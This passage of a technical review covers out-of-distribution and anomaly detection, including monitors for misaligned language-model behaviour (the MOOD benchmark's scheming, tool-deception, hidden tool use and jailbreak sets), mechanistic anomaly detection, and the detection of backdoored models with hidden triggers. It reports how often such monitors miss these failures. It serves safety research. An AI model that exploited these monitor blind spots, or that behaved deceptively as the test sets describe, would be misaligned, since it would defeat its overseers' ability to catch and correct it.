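1. describe the system and its operating conditions, and identify the hazards;
2. work out how each learned component could contribute to a hazard, and set safety requirements for it;
3. show that the training data are suitable and justify how they trained the model;
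4. have independent testers check the model on separate data;
5. monitor the system in use and keep the safety case up to date.

An AUROC from a public benchmark provides very little of the evidence needed to deploy a detector. The detector has to be tested on the network that will actually be deployed. Retraining that network with a new recipe is a reason to test again, given how much the recipe affected the rankings of Krumpl and colleagues. The tests also have to cover the response to an alarm. In the robot-arm experiment of Haider and colleagues, detectors with a good AUROC often raised the alarm too late to prevent a drop.

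## Do these methods work on language models?

It's fairly clear which images are new to an ImageNet classifier, because it has a thousand classes and anyone can inspect its training set. It's harder to tell which text is new to a language model trained on much of the public web. The model has no list of classes, its training data contain at least some text on almost every subject, and its developers usually keep those data private.

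*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) defines a text x as out of distribution if its probability under the training distribution, p(x), is below a threshold ε. This definition works reasonably well for a model with one narrow job, such as summarising BBC news articles. It's harder to apply to a general model, because almost every long text is a new sequence of words. Each extra word also lowers p(x), so a fixed threshold would tend to flag long texts and accept short ones.

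"The training distribution" also has more than one meaning for language models. Developers first train a model to predict web text, then train it on selected conversations that show how it should behave. Stories about a deceitful assistant could be common in the web text but absent from the conversations. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) use the later training as the reference, arguing that models learn most of their safety behaviour there.

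### Perplexity

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict each token from those before it. For a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N, the perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) · Σₙ log p(uₙ | u₁, …, uₙ₋₁))

If a model gives four tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product of those probabilities is 1/256 and the perplexity is 256^(1/4) = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. Averaging over tokens stops long texts from scoring as unusual just because they are long.

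*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses perplexity as a stand-in for unfamiliarity when the training data are private. The evidence for this comes from OLMo, a model with a public training corpus. OLMo's perplexity on a statement closely tracked how often the statement's short word sequences occur in that corpus.

But perplexity is a likelihood score, so it has the same weakness that density models have with images of house numbers. Predictable text can score as familiar whatever it is about. Averaging over tokens can also hide a short anomaly. Suppose 195 tokens of a conversation have a probability of 1/4 each and five strange ones have a probability of 1/1,000 each. The perplexity is then 4.6, compared with 4.0 if all 200 tokens were ordinary. A normal conversation on a less predictable subject could easily score higher than 4.6.

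### Distances between activations

A language model also computes a vector of internal activations for every token at every layer. To use the Mahalanobis distance, a detector has to turn these into one vector per text, usually by averaging them or by taking the last token's vector.

Averaging a text's token features can erase the correlations a detector needs. In an example from Hofmann and colleagues, every text has two tokens with two features each. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The two features have the same sign in familiar tokens and opposite signs in unfamiliar ones, but both kinds of text average to about (0, 0). A Gram matrix would separate them because it sums the products of the two features across tokens, which gives about 2 for familiar texts and about −2 for unfamiliar ones.

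AP-OOD, the method of Hofmann and colleagues, replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns which tokens to weight most. They tested it on PEGASUS, a summarisation model trained on XSUM, a set of news articles with short summaries. The table gives the AUROC for articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and the average AUROC over four unfamiliar datasets.

| Score | CNN and *Daily Mail* | Average of four |
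|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 41.7% | 63.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance, averaged input activations | 69.0% | 88.4% |
| AP-OOD, input activations | 97.5% | 98.9% |

The gain was smaller on English-to-French translation, where AP-OOD lowered the average FPR95 to 70.4%, from 77.1% for the best earlier result.

### The MOOD benchmark

Feng and colleagues tested whether such scores can help catch bad behaviour that nobody anticipated. Developers often run a chatbot alongside a guard model, a classifier that reads each conversation and estimates the probability that it is unsafe. Existing guard models have been trained on so many kinds of failure that it's hard to find a new one to test them on. The benchmark they used, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), therefore comes with a restricted training set, and they trained their own guard models on it.

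The seven test sets contain failures that the training set leaves out. Some have unusual prompts, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. Others pair ordinary prompts with unusual responses, such as extreme flattery. They compared four types of detector:

- an ensemble of five guard models, scored by the most suspicious member;
- the perplexity of a model trained on the safe conversations;
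- the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's last-token activations from those of safe conversations;
- a model instructed to rate how certain it is that a conversation is acceptable.

To combine a detector with the guard model, they add the scores:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x)

The weight λ is the largest that doesn't reduce recall (the share of unsafe conversations caught) on familiar conversations, so setting it requires no OOD data. Every threshold allows false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives recall for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B.

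| Test set | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Deception about missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
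| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, adding both detectors raised average recall from 39% to 45%, which matches the 44.8% in a second table. These averages include the familiar unsafe conversations. On the seven unfamiliar sets alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%, a slightly larger gain, but the combined monitor still missed about three in five of the failures it was built to catch.

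Average perplexity missed nearly all the insecure code and the deception about tools. Feng and colleagues found that only a few tokens in a typical tool-deception conversation had high perplexity, so averaging hid them, whereas flattery raised perplexity across many tokens. The Mahalanobis distance has a different limit, because the guard model's activations for familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe, and several unfamiliar sets fell along the same line. This was probably because the model had lost other differences in training.

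The ensemble did slightly worse than a single guard model, at 37.1%, because its members' scores were highly correlated.

Adding detectors can improve results as much as using a much larger model. In the Qwen2.5 family, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 36.7% with both detectors, while one with 32 billion parameters reached 36.0% without any. But this narrow lead depends on the scheming conversations, where the small model did better even without detectors (35.8% to 24.8%). On attempts to control the user, the large model was 12 points ahead. Adding both detectors to Gemma 2 27B, the largest Gemma model tested, raised the average only from 40.4% to 40.8%.

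The 1% false-alarm rate applies only to safe conversations that resemble the training data. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, while the version with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut this to 7.6% without lowering average recall. However, each new kind of harmless change could cause similarly many false alarms until someone notices it and adds examples.

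### Is the output there for the normal reason?

Paul Christiano proposed a different kind of test in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

Suppose a diamond sits in a vault, and a model predicts what several cameras will show over the next hour. The owner has trusted data in which the diamond always looks safe because it is safe. The predictions in those data are strongly correlated, because cameras at different angles show the same diamond and it stays the same from one moment to the next. Christiano's plan has two steps.

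1. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights and its inputs, of why its predictions have these correlations on the trusted data.
2. When the model predicts for a new case that the diamond will look safe, check whether the same explanation covers that prediction.

If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect copy, the camera feeds still match. A monitor that looked for broken correlations would find none, and model splintering wouldn't occur, because the features would still be correlated. But the usual explanation for the match, that the cameras are recording one stable object, no longer applies. The plan also differs from ordinary outlier detection, because a model can process an input normally or abnormally regardless of how unusual the input is.

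A real model would probably have many reasons for the same prediction, and the trusted data might contain a few bad cases. Christiano therefore suggests choosing a small fraction ε that is larger than the fraction of bad cases. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases might be the complete set of good reasons, so the monitor flags a new case if at least one such set fails to explain it.

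For example, suppose three separate reasons account for 70%, 29.9% and 0.1% of the trusted cases, and ε is 0.5%. The first two reasons explain 99.9% of the cases, so the monitor flags a new case that depends on the third. If a thousand reasons accounted for 0.1% each, any one of them could be left out, and the monitor would flag every case that depended on a single reason. Christiano acknowledges this kind of false alarm but expects it to be manageable.

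He thinks a more severe problem is that a truly new solution has no normal reason for working. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted data, a clever new defence against a thief would look as abnormal as tampering with the cameras. Similarly, a new cancer drug can't cure patients for the normal reason if nobody has been cured before.

Christiano replies that the monitor should check a later step. The drug may make a patient healthy in a new way, as long as the patient looks healthy because they are healthy, as usual. To locate that step, he uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. On trusted data, their readings agree because both depend on the diamond being there. They still agree for that reason if a new defence works, but if someone fakes both readings, they agree for a different reason.

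This seems broadly right, but it depends on a precise definition of "explanation", which ARC didn't have in 2022. Christiano also wrote that finding explanations for real models might be impossible. As a fallback, he suggested that for some uses the monitor doesn't need to accept new solutions automatically, because people can examine whatever it flags.

### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

Researchers have mostly tested a simpler idea, that a model's activations will look unusual when it reaches an answer in an unusual way. To test this, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained "quirky" language models to answer correctly when a question mentions Alice and to follow a fixed but unreliable rule when it mentions Bob. The rule sometimes gives the right answer. The detector learns only from easy Alice questions and must then distinguish Alice questions from Bob questions on harder problems.

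In the first experiments, published in 2023, a simple detector reached an average AUROC of 95%, but it could have succeeded just by detecting the name. EleutherAI therefore introduced 16 names that behave like Alice and 16 that behave like Bob, and tested the detectors only on names absent from their training data. On Mistral 7B, the best average fell to 87%. A detector that could also use the unlabelled test questions as a batch averaged 94%. Using the batch helps because all the Bob questions are unusual in the same way.

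The results on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, were much weaker outside arithmetic. The table gives the average AUROC across detectors and the AUROC of the best detector, from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025).

| Questions | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86.4% | 100% | 93.2% | 100% |
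| Multiplication | 88.6% | 100% | 92.1% | 100% |
| City populations | 90.9% | 98.7% | 49.4% | 58.1% |
| Sentiment of a text | 48.8% | 76.0% | 52.8% | 74.1% |

On three other kinds of question, Llama never properly learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was little to detect. It did learn the difference for populations and sentiment, but the detectors still did badly. The population test was harder than intended, because the correct answer was always "true" for the easy Alice questions and always "false" for the hard ones. That can't fully explain the poor results, since detectors on Mistral handled the same shift.

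The best predictor of success was how far apart the model's activations were for the two characters. EleutherAI measured this at each layer as

separation = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ)

Here μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the centroids (average activation vectors) for each character, and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the activations. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly above 0.1. If half the questions are Bob's, the share of total variance due to the gap between the centroids is a quarter of the separation, so these thresholds correspond to 0.25% and 2.5% of the variance. Llama had less separation than Mistral.

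This explains the failures but doesn't help predict them, because calculating the separation requires labelled examples of Bob. A model could follow a different rule while its average activations barely change.

Trying other detectors on the same activations helped little. The Mahalanobis distance and a method based on local density had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so both tended to fail in the same places. Johnston and colleagues conclude that "no detector is effective across all models and tasks", and EleutherAI had by then given the work a lower priority. These results are evidence against using distances between activations more than against Christiano's plan, since none of the detectors constructs an explanation of the model's behaviour.

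### Functional attribution

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) looks at how changes in a model's weights affect its outputs. If two answers depend on the same internal mechanism, small changes to the weights should affect both similarly.

1. Collect trusted inputs that the model is known to process normally.
2. Make many small random changes to the model's weights, keeping them close to the original values.
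3. After each change, record the loss on every trusted input and on the new input. The correct answer for the new input is unknown, so the loss measures how far the changed model departs from the original model's answer.
4. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted input, and average the results. A low average suggests an abnormal mechanism.

Here is a small example with four changed versions of a model.

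| Input | Loss in versions 1 to 4 | Correlation with trusted input |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 | 1 |
| New input A | 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 | 1 |
| New input B | 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 | 0 |

Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone trains a model to show only when a particular trigger is present. The table gives AUROC for language models that answered with a fixed hostile phrase when the trigger was present and normally otherwise. The simple trigger was a tag in the prompt, and the complex one was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer.

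| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis | Best other activation method | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 94.3% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 97.3% | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, complex | 55.4% | 76.1% | 98.2% |

The result on the complex trigger is the most important change since 2025, because the method worked where the Mahalanobis distance was close to guessing. Keenan and colleagues also report that it separated the two characters in the quirky models, which is closer to Christiano's problem. In the backdoor tests, anyone reading the hostile phrase would know that something was wrong, and some of the drop in correlation could come from the unusual wording. Their image tests avoid this objection because a backdoored picture gets an ordinary label such as "airplane". The method also beat the earlier defences on average in those tests.

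On the *OpenOOD* near-OOD test for CIFAR-10, the version of the method that scores one image at a time had an AUROC of 86.5%, lower than the maximum softmax probability or nearest neighbours. The method is also slow. Checking one text on a powerful graphics processor took about 12 seconds with Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B, while the activation methods took about 0.1 seconds with Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation monitor to select suspicious cases for the slower check, but this would miss any case the monitor accepts.

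The trusted inputs also need to be checked for more than correct answers. Bob's rule often gives the right answer, so a set chosen by correctness alone could include inputs that the model processed in Bob's way. In a test on a CIFAR-10 network, AUROC fell from 98.4% to 93.1% when 5% of the trusted images contained the backdoor trigger.

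## Can any detector recognise every new environment?

No single detector can recognise every new environment, because the best detector depends on what the novel inputs look like, which is usually unknown. Suppose familiar inputs have density p and novel ones have density q. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging the inputs with the largest values of q(x) / p(x) catches the most novel inputs at a given false-alarm rate. Training data can be used to estimate p but not q, because they contain only familiar inputs.

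In this example, a single feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on familiar inputs. The table shows the share of novel inputs that each of three detectors catches at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Values flagged | Mean rises to 2 | Mean falls to −2 | Standard deviation shrinks to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.64 | 64% | 0.01% | 0% |
| More than 1.96 from zero | 52% | 52% | 0% |
| Within 0.063 of zero | 0.7% | 0.7% | 47% |

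The first detector is the best possible if the mean rises, but useless if it falls. The second flags inputs with the lowest densities. This is a reasonable compromise between detecting a rise and detecting a fall, but it completely misses the shrinking spread.

A perfect model of the familiar data may not give the best detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* uses the case where the mean rises to 2. Flagging inputs with low density under the true model gives an AUROC of 86%. A badly wrong model, with its mean far below zero, reaches 92%, the highest possible in this case, because its density falls steadily as x rises and so ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio.

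Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath found a similar effect in images. They used samples from a Glow model as the familiar data, so they knew the true density. The true density separated these samples from celebrity portraits with an AUROC of 96%, but a second Glow model, only partly trained on the samples, reached 98%.

### Environments inside the accepted region

A detector that accepts 95% of familiar inputs divides all possible inputs into an accepted region and a flagged region. If every input from a new environment falls inside the accepted region, the detector misses all of them. For example, the second detector in the table accepts values from −1.96 to 1.96, so it would never flag an input from an environment where the feature always lies between 1 and 1.5.

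A batch test would detect this change quickly, because the average of five such values is typically about 1.25, which is 2.8 standard errors from zero. A long run without alarms would also suggest a change, since a hundred familiar inputs have only a 0.6% chance of raising none.

### The 2021 impossibility result

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that every score for single inputs has blind spots of this kind, even one computed from the exact density of the familiar data. The proof assumes only that different inputs can have the same score.

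1. Choose any score S(x) and find its distribution on familiar inputs.
2. Build a new distribution by shifting probability between inputs that have the same score.
3. The inputs now follow a different distribution, but their scores follow the old one.
4. Any threshold therefore flags the same share of novel inputs as of familiar ones, and the AUROC is 50%.

Without assumptions about the novel inputs, no detector can guarantee anything better than chance.

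In one example, the familiar data have two independent Gaussian features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The new environment flips the sign of the second feature whenever the two features have opposite signs. Each feature keeps its old distribution, but their correlation rises from 0 to 2/π ≈ 0.64. The density of the familiar data depends only on a point's distance from the origin, which the flip leaves unchanged, so a density score can't distinguish the two environments.

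A detector that flags pairs with matching signs would have an AUROC of 75% here. But if both features became ten times larger and kept their signs, that detector would do no better than chance, and the density score would work well.

The theorem is about single inputs. A batch test based on the maximum mean discrepancy with a Gaussian kernel can do better, because this discrepancy is zero only if two distributions are identical. Given enough independent inputs, the test will detect any particular change in P(x), but no fixed number of inputs is enough for every change.

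### When can detection be learned?

More training data might seem to be the answer. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied whether it is. They call a familiar distribution together with a novel one a domain. The learner knows which domains are possible, but it sees only n labelled familiar examples from one of them. If a share α of later inputs are novel, a rule's risk is

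risk = (1 − α) · (error on familiar inputs) + α · (error on novel inputs)

Detection is learnable if, as the number of training examples grows, a single algorithm's expected risk approaches that of the best available rule at a rate that holds for every possible domain.

A detector generally can't recognise every new environment if familiar and novel inputs overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and novel ones between 1 and 3. An input between 1 and 2 could be either. The best rule accepts it if fewer than half of all inputs are novel and flags it if more than half are. A detector trained without any novel inputs can't estimate that share, so it can't adjust its rule.

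Ruling out overlap isn't enough either. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is still not learnable over all domains without overlap if the available rules meet three conditions:

- their VC dimension is finite, where the VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way;
- for every input, at least one rule flags it;
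- there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept.

Neural networks typically meet all three when the inputs are continuous. The result is surprising because a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that ordinary classification is learnable.

They also found conditions under which detection is learnable:

- **Finitely many possible inputs.** If there is no overlap and the network is large enough, detection is learnable, and for fully connected networks it is learnable only in this case. Digital images technically qualify, but there are about 10^7398 possible images in the CIFAR-10 format, so the guarantee has little practical value.
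- **Finitely many familiar distributions.** If the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, one rule is close to the best at accepting familiar inputs and also at flagging every kind of novelty that might accompany them.
- **A gap.** If novel inputs are always at least some fixed distance from familiar ones, a nearest-neighbour detector works, given a closed and bounded input space and familiar classes that are themselves learnable.

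The last condition fits far OOD. Near OOD may involve overlap, and Fang and colleagues leave its theory as an open question. In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues proved similar impossibility results for AUROC, which doesn't depend on α, and concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability by letting the required amount of data depend on the domain. Even then, a lack of overlap between familiar and novel inputs isn't enough to make detection learnable, because infinitely many domains fit any finite training set. They show that no algorithm can guarantee an expected risk below α(1 − α) for all such domains, where α is the share of inputs that are novel. If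 a tenth of the inputs are novel, this limit is 9%, only slightly below the 10% risk of a detector that accepts every input.

Detection becomes learnable in this weaker sense if the size of the gap is known. The algorithm accepts any input that lies within the gap's width of a training example. It never accepts a novel input, and it eventually accepts nearly all familiar ones. Detection is also learnable without a known gap if there is no overlap and either the familiar or the novel density is smooth to a known degree. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may often have such properties, which would explain why detectors do better in practice than the impossibility results imply.

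The algorithm can need a huge number of training examples, though. Suppose familiar inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1 and the gap is 0.1. With two features, the algorithm needs at least 13 training examples before it accepts half of the familiar inputs, and with 20 features it needs at least 48 trillion. Real data usually occupy a tiny part of the space, so nearest-neighbour detectors need far fewer examples than this, but the theorem doesn't give a number.

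### A change that no input reveals

All these results assume that the inputs change, but in concept shift they can stay the same. The theory of Fang and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it defines novel inputs as those whose labels are outside the training classes.

Suppose a recycling plant uses a camera and a classifier to sort rubbish, and a tenth of the items are black plastic. The classifier labels 98% of each kind of item correctly. Then the plant's buyer stops accepting black plastic, so its correct label changes from "recycle" to "discard". The same items keep arriving in the same proportions, but the classifier now mislabels 98% of the black plastic, and its overall accuracy falls from 98% to 88.4%.

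The pictures have the same distribution as before, and so does everything computed from them, including densities, features, confidence and disagreements between classifiers. Any test based on these therefore raises an alarm exactly as often as before the change.

A few correct labels would reveal the problem:

| What an inspector labels | Alarm rule | False alarms | Changes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
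| 1 item of black plastic | The classifier is wrong | 2% | 98% |
| 36 random items | The classifier is wrong at least 3 times | 3.5% | 80% |

Knowing where to look matters even more when the affected group is small. If only one item in a thousand were black plastic, the overall error rate would rise from 2% to 2.096%. The inspector would have to label about 130,000 random items to detect this with 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate, but labelling a single black plastic item would still be enough.

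### What the features leave out

A network can also make an ordinary change in the inputs undetectable by discarding the information that would reveal it. If its features have the same distribution in two environments, so does every score computed from them.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a small network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks. The network was 95% accurate on these classes. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%.

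The paper measures this loss in ImageNet networks by training a linear classifier, called an oracle, on features from both familiar and OOD images. No real detector has such training data. The paper calls the gap between the oracle's AUROC on held-out images and 100% an irreducible error. "Irreducible" seems too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary. If the OOD features formed a ring around the familiar ones, the oracle would fail, but a simple distance measure would separate them perfectly. The oracle also uses only the network's final features, and earlier layers may have kept the missing information.

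Useful information can also be present but hard to find. Choosing the number of principal components with the help of the OOD images raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average across four networks. But components chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. The right features depend on the novelty, as the right test did in the one-feature example.

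### Do classifiers answer the wrong question?

The paper, which first appeared as a position paper in 2025, argues more broadly that detectors built on classifiers measure something other than whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature-based detectors measure whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, and output-based detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose. A classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs by their ears, for example, might confidently label an airplane "cat" because of its pointed tail.

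In the experiments, output-based scores mistook familiar images for new ones and new images for familiar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is correct and the classifier's low confidence is justified. Output-based scores separated these photographs from the new classes of ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. The classifiers were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar images, so detection of these textures was close to chance. Across 14 models, the average FPR95 of output-based scores was over 60%.

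The evidence from language is less convincing. A model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another classified over 95% of the examples in a second dataset, SNLI, as in-distribution. But SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so this classification was correct if only new classes count as OOD.

The paper also argues that the usual remedies don't solve the problem:

- **Hybrids.** Adding a Mahalanobis score to the maximum softmax probability helped some models on textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM wasn't consistently better than its simpler rivals either.
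- **Outlier exposure.** It improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits. It also lowered the network's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes under covariate shift, where a user would want the network to keep working.
- **Scale.** Larger models with more pretraining generally did better. But even a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data lost more than 5 points of AUROC on ImageNet-OOD to features that the oracle couldn't separate, and real detectors did worse than the oracle.
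- **Epistemic uncertainty.** With unlimited familiar data, the paper argues, a model's parameters would be known exactly and epistemic uncertainty would disappear, although novel inputs would still exist.

The argument about epistemic uncertainty seems the weakest. The supporting experiment treated only a network's last, linear layer as uncertain. Enough data will determine that layer's weights, but may not determine the weights of a more flexible model. For example, if every blegg in the training data is a blue egg and every rube is a red cube, more data of the same kind cannot show whether colour or shape defines them, so models trained on them could still disagree about a red egg.

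The results for the other remedies are more persuasive, but they show only that these remedies are unreliable. Outlier exposure still improved detection in most of the tests, and greater scale generally helped.

### Detecting the shifts that someone has named

A detector can be useful without recognising every kind of novelty. A hospital might only want to know about a new scanner, a different group of patients or a mislabelled body part. Specifying these changes provides the assumptions that the impossibility results show a detector needs, and lets developers collect or simulate examples. Knowing what to look for can also make a hidden change easy to detect. For example, a monitor can record which birds appear on which backgrounds.

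The position paper tests this reply with a network trained on keyboards, porcupines and a third class, "other", made up of cups and skyscrapers. The network recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to the familiar classes. The experimenters measured closeness from the names of the classes, so "mouse" may have counted as similar to "keyboard" because it also names a computer device. Still, the result supports the reply only for new objects that resemble the examples of "other".

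Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the ranking of detectors correlated with the geometry of a network's features, with coefficients from 0.37 to 0.70. This is some further evidence that detection is less arbitrary in practice than the worst case allows. But they learned the relationship between ranking and geometry from detectors' results on a particular collection of OOD image datasets. Their test on a new network shows that the relationship carries over to another architecture, but it doesn't show whether it holds for other kinds of novelty.

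Naming more shifts makes each one harder to detect, because each needs its own monitor and all the monitors share one limit on false alarms. Suppose each named shift raises a different feature by three standard deviations, and the total false-alarm rate must stay at or below 5%.

| Named shifts | False-alarm rate of each monitor | Shifted inputs caught by the right monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 91% |
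| 10 | 0.5% | 66% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 39% |

The drop in the detection rate almost disappears if the new conditions last long enough to average each feature over several inputs. With a hundred monitors, averaging over four independent inputs raises the detection rate from 39% to 99.7%. Averaging doesn't help with a change that none of the monitors measures, such as the new rule about black plastic.
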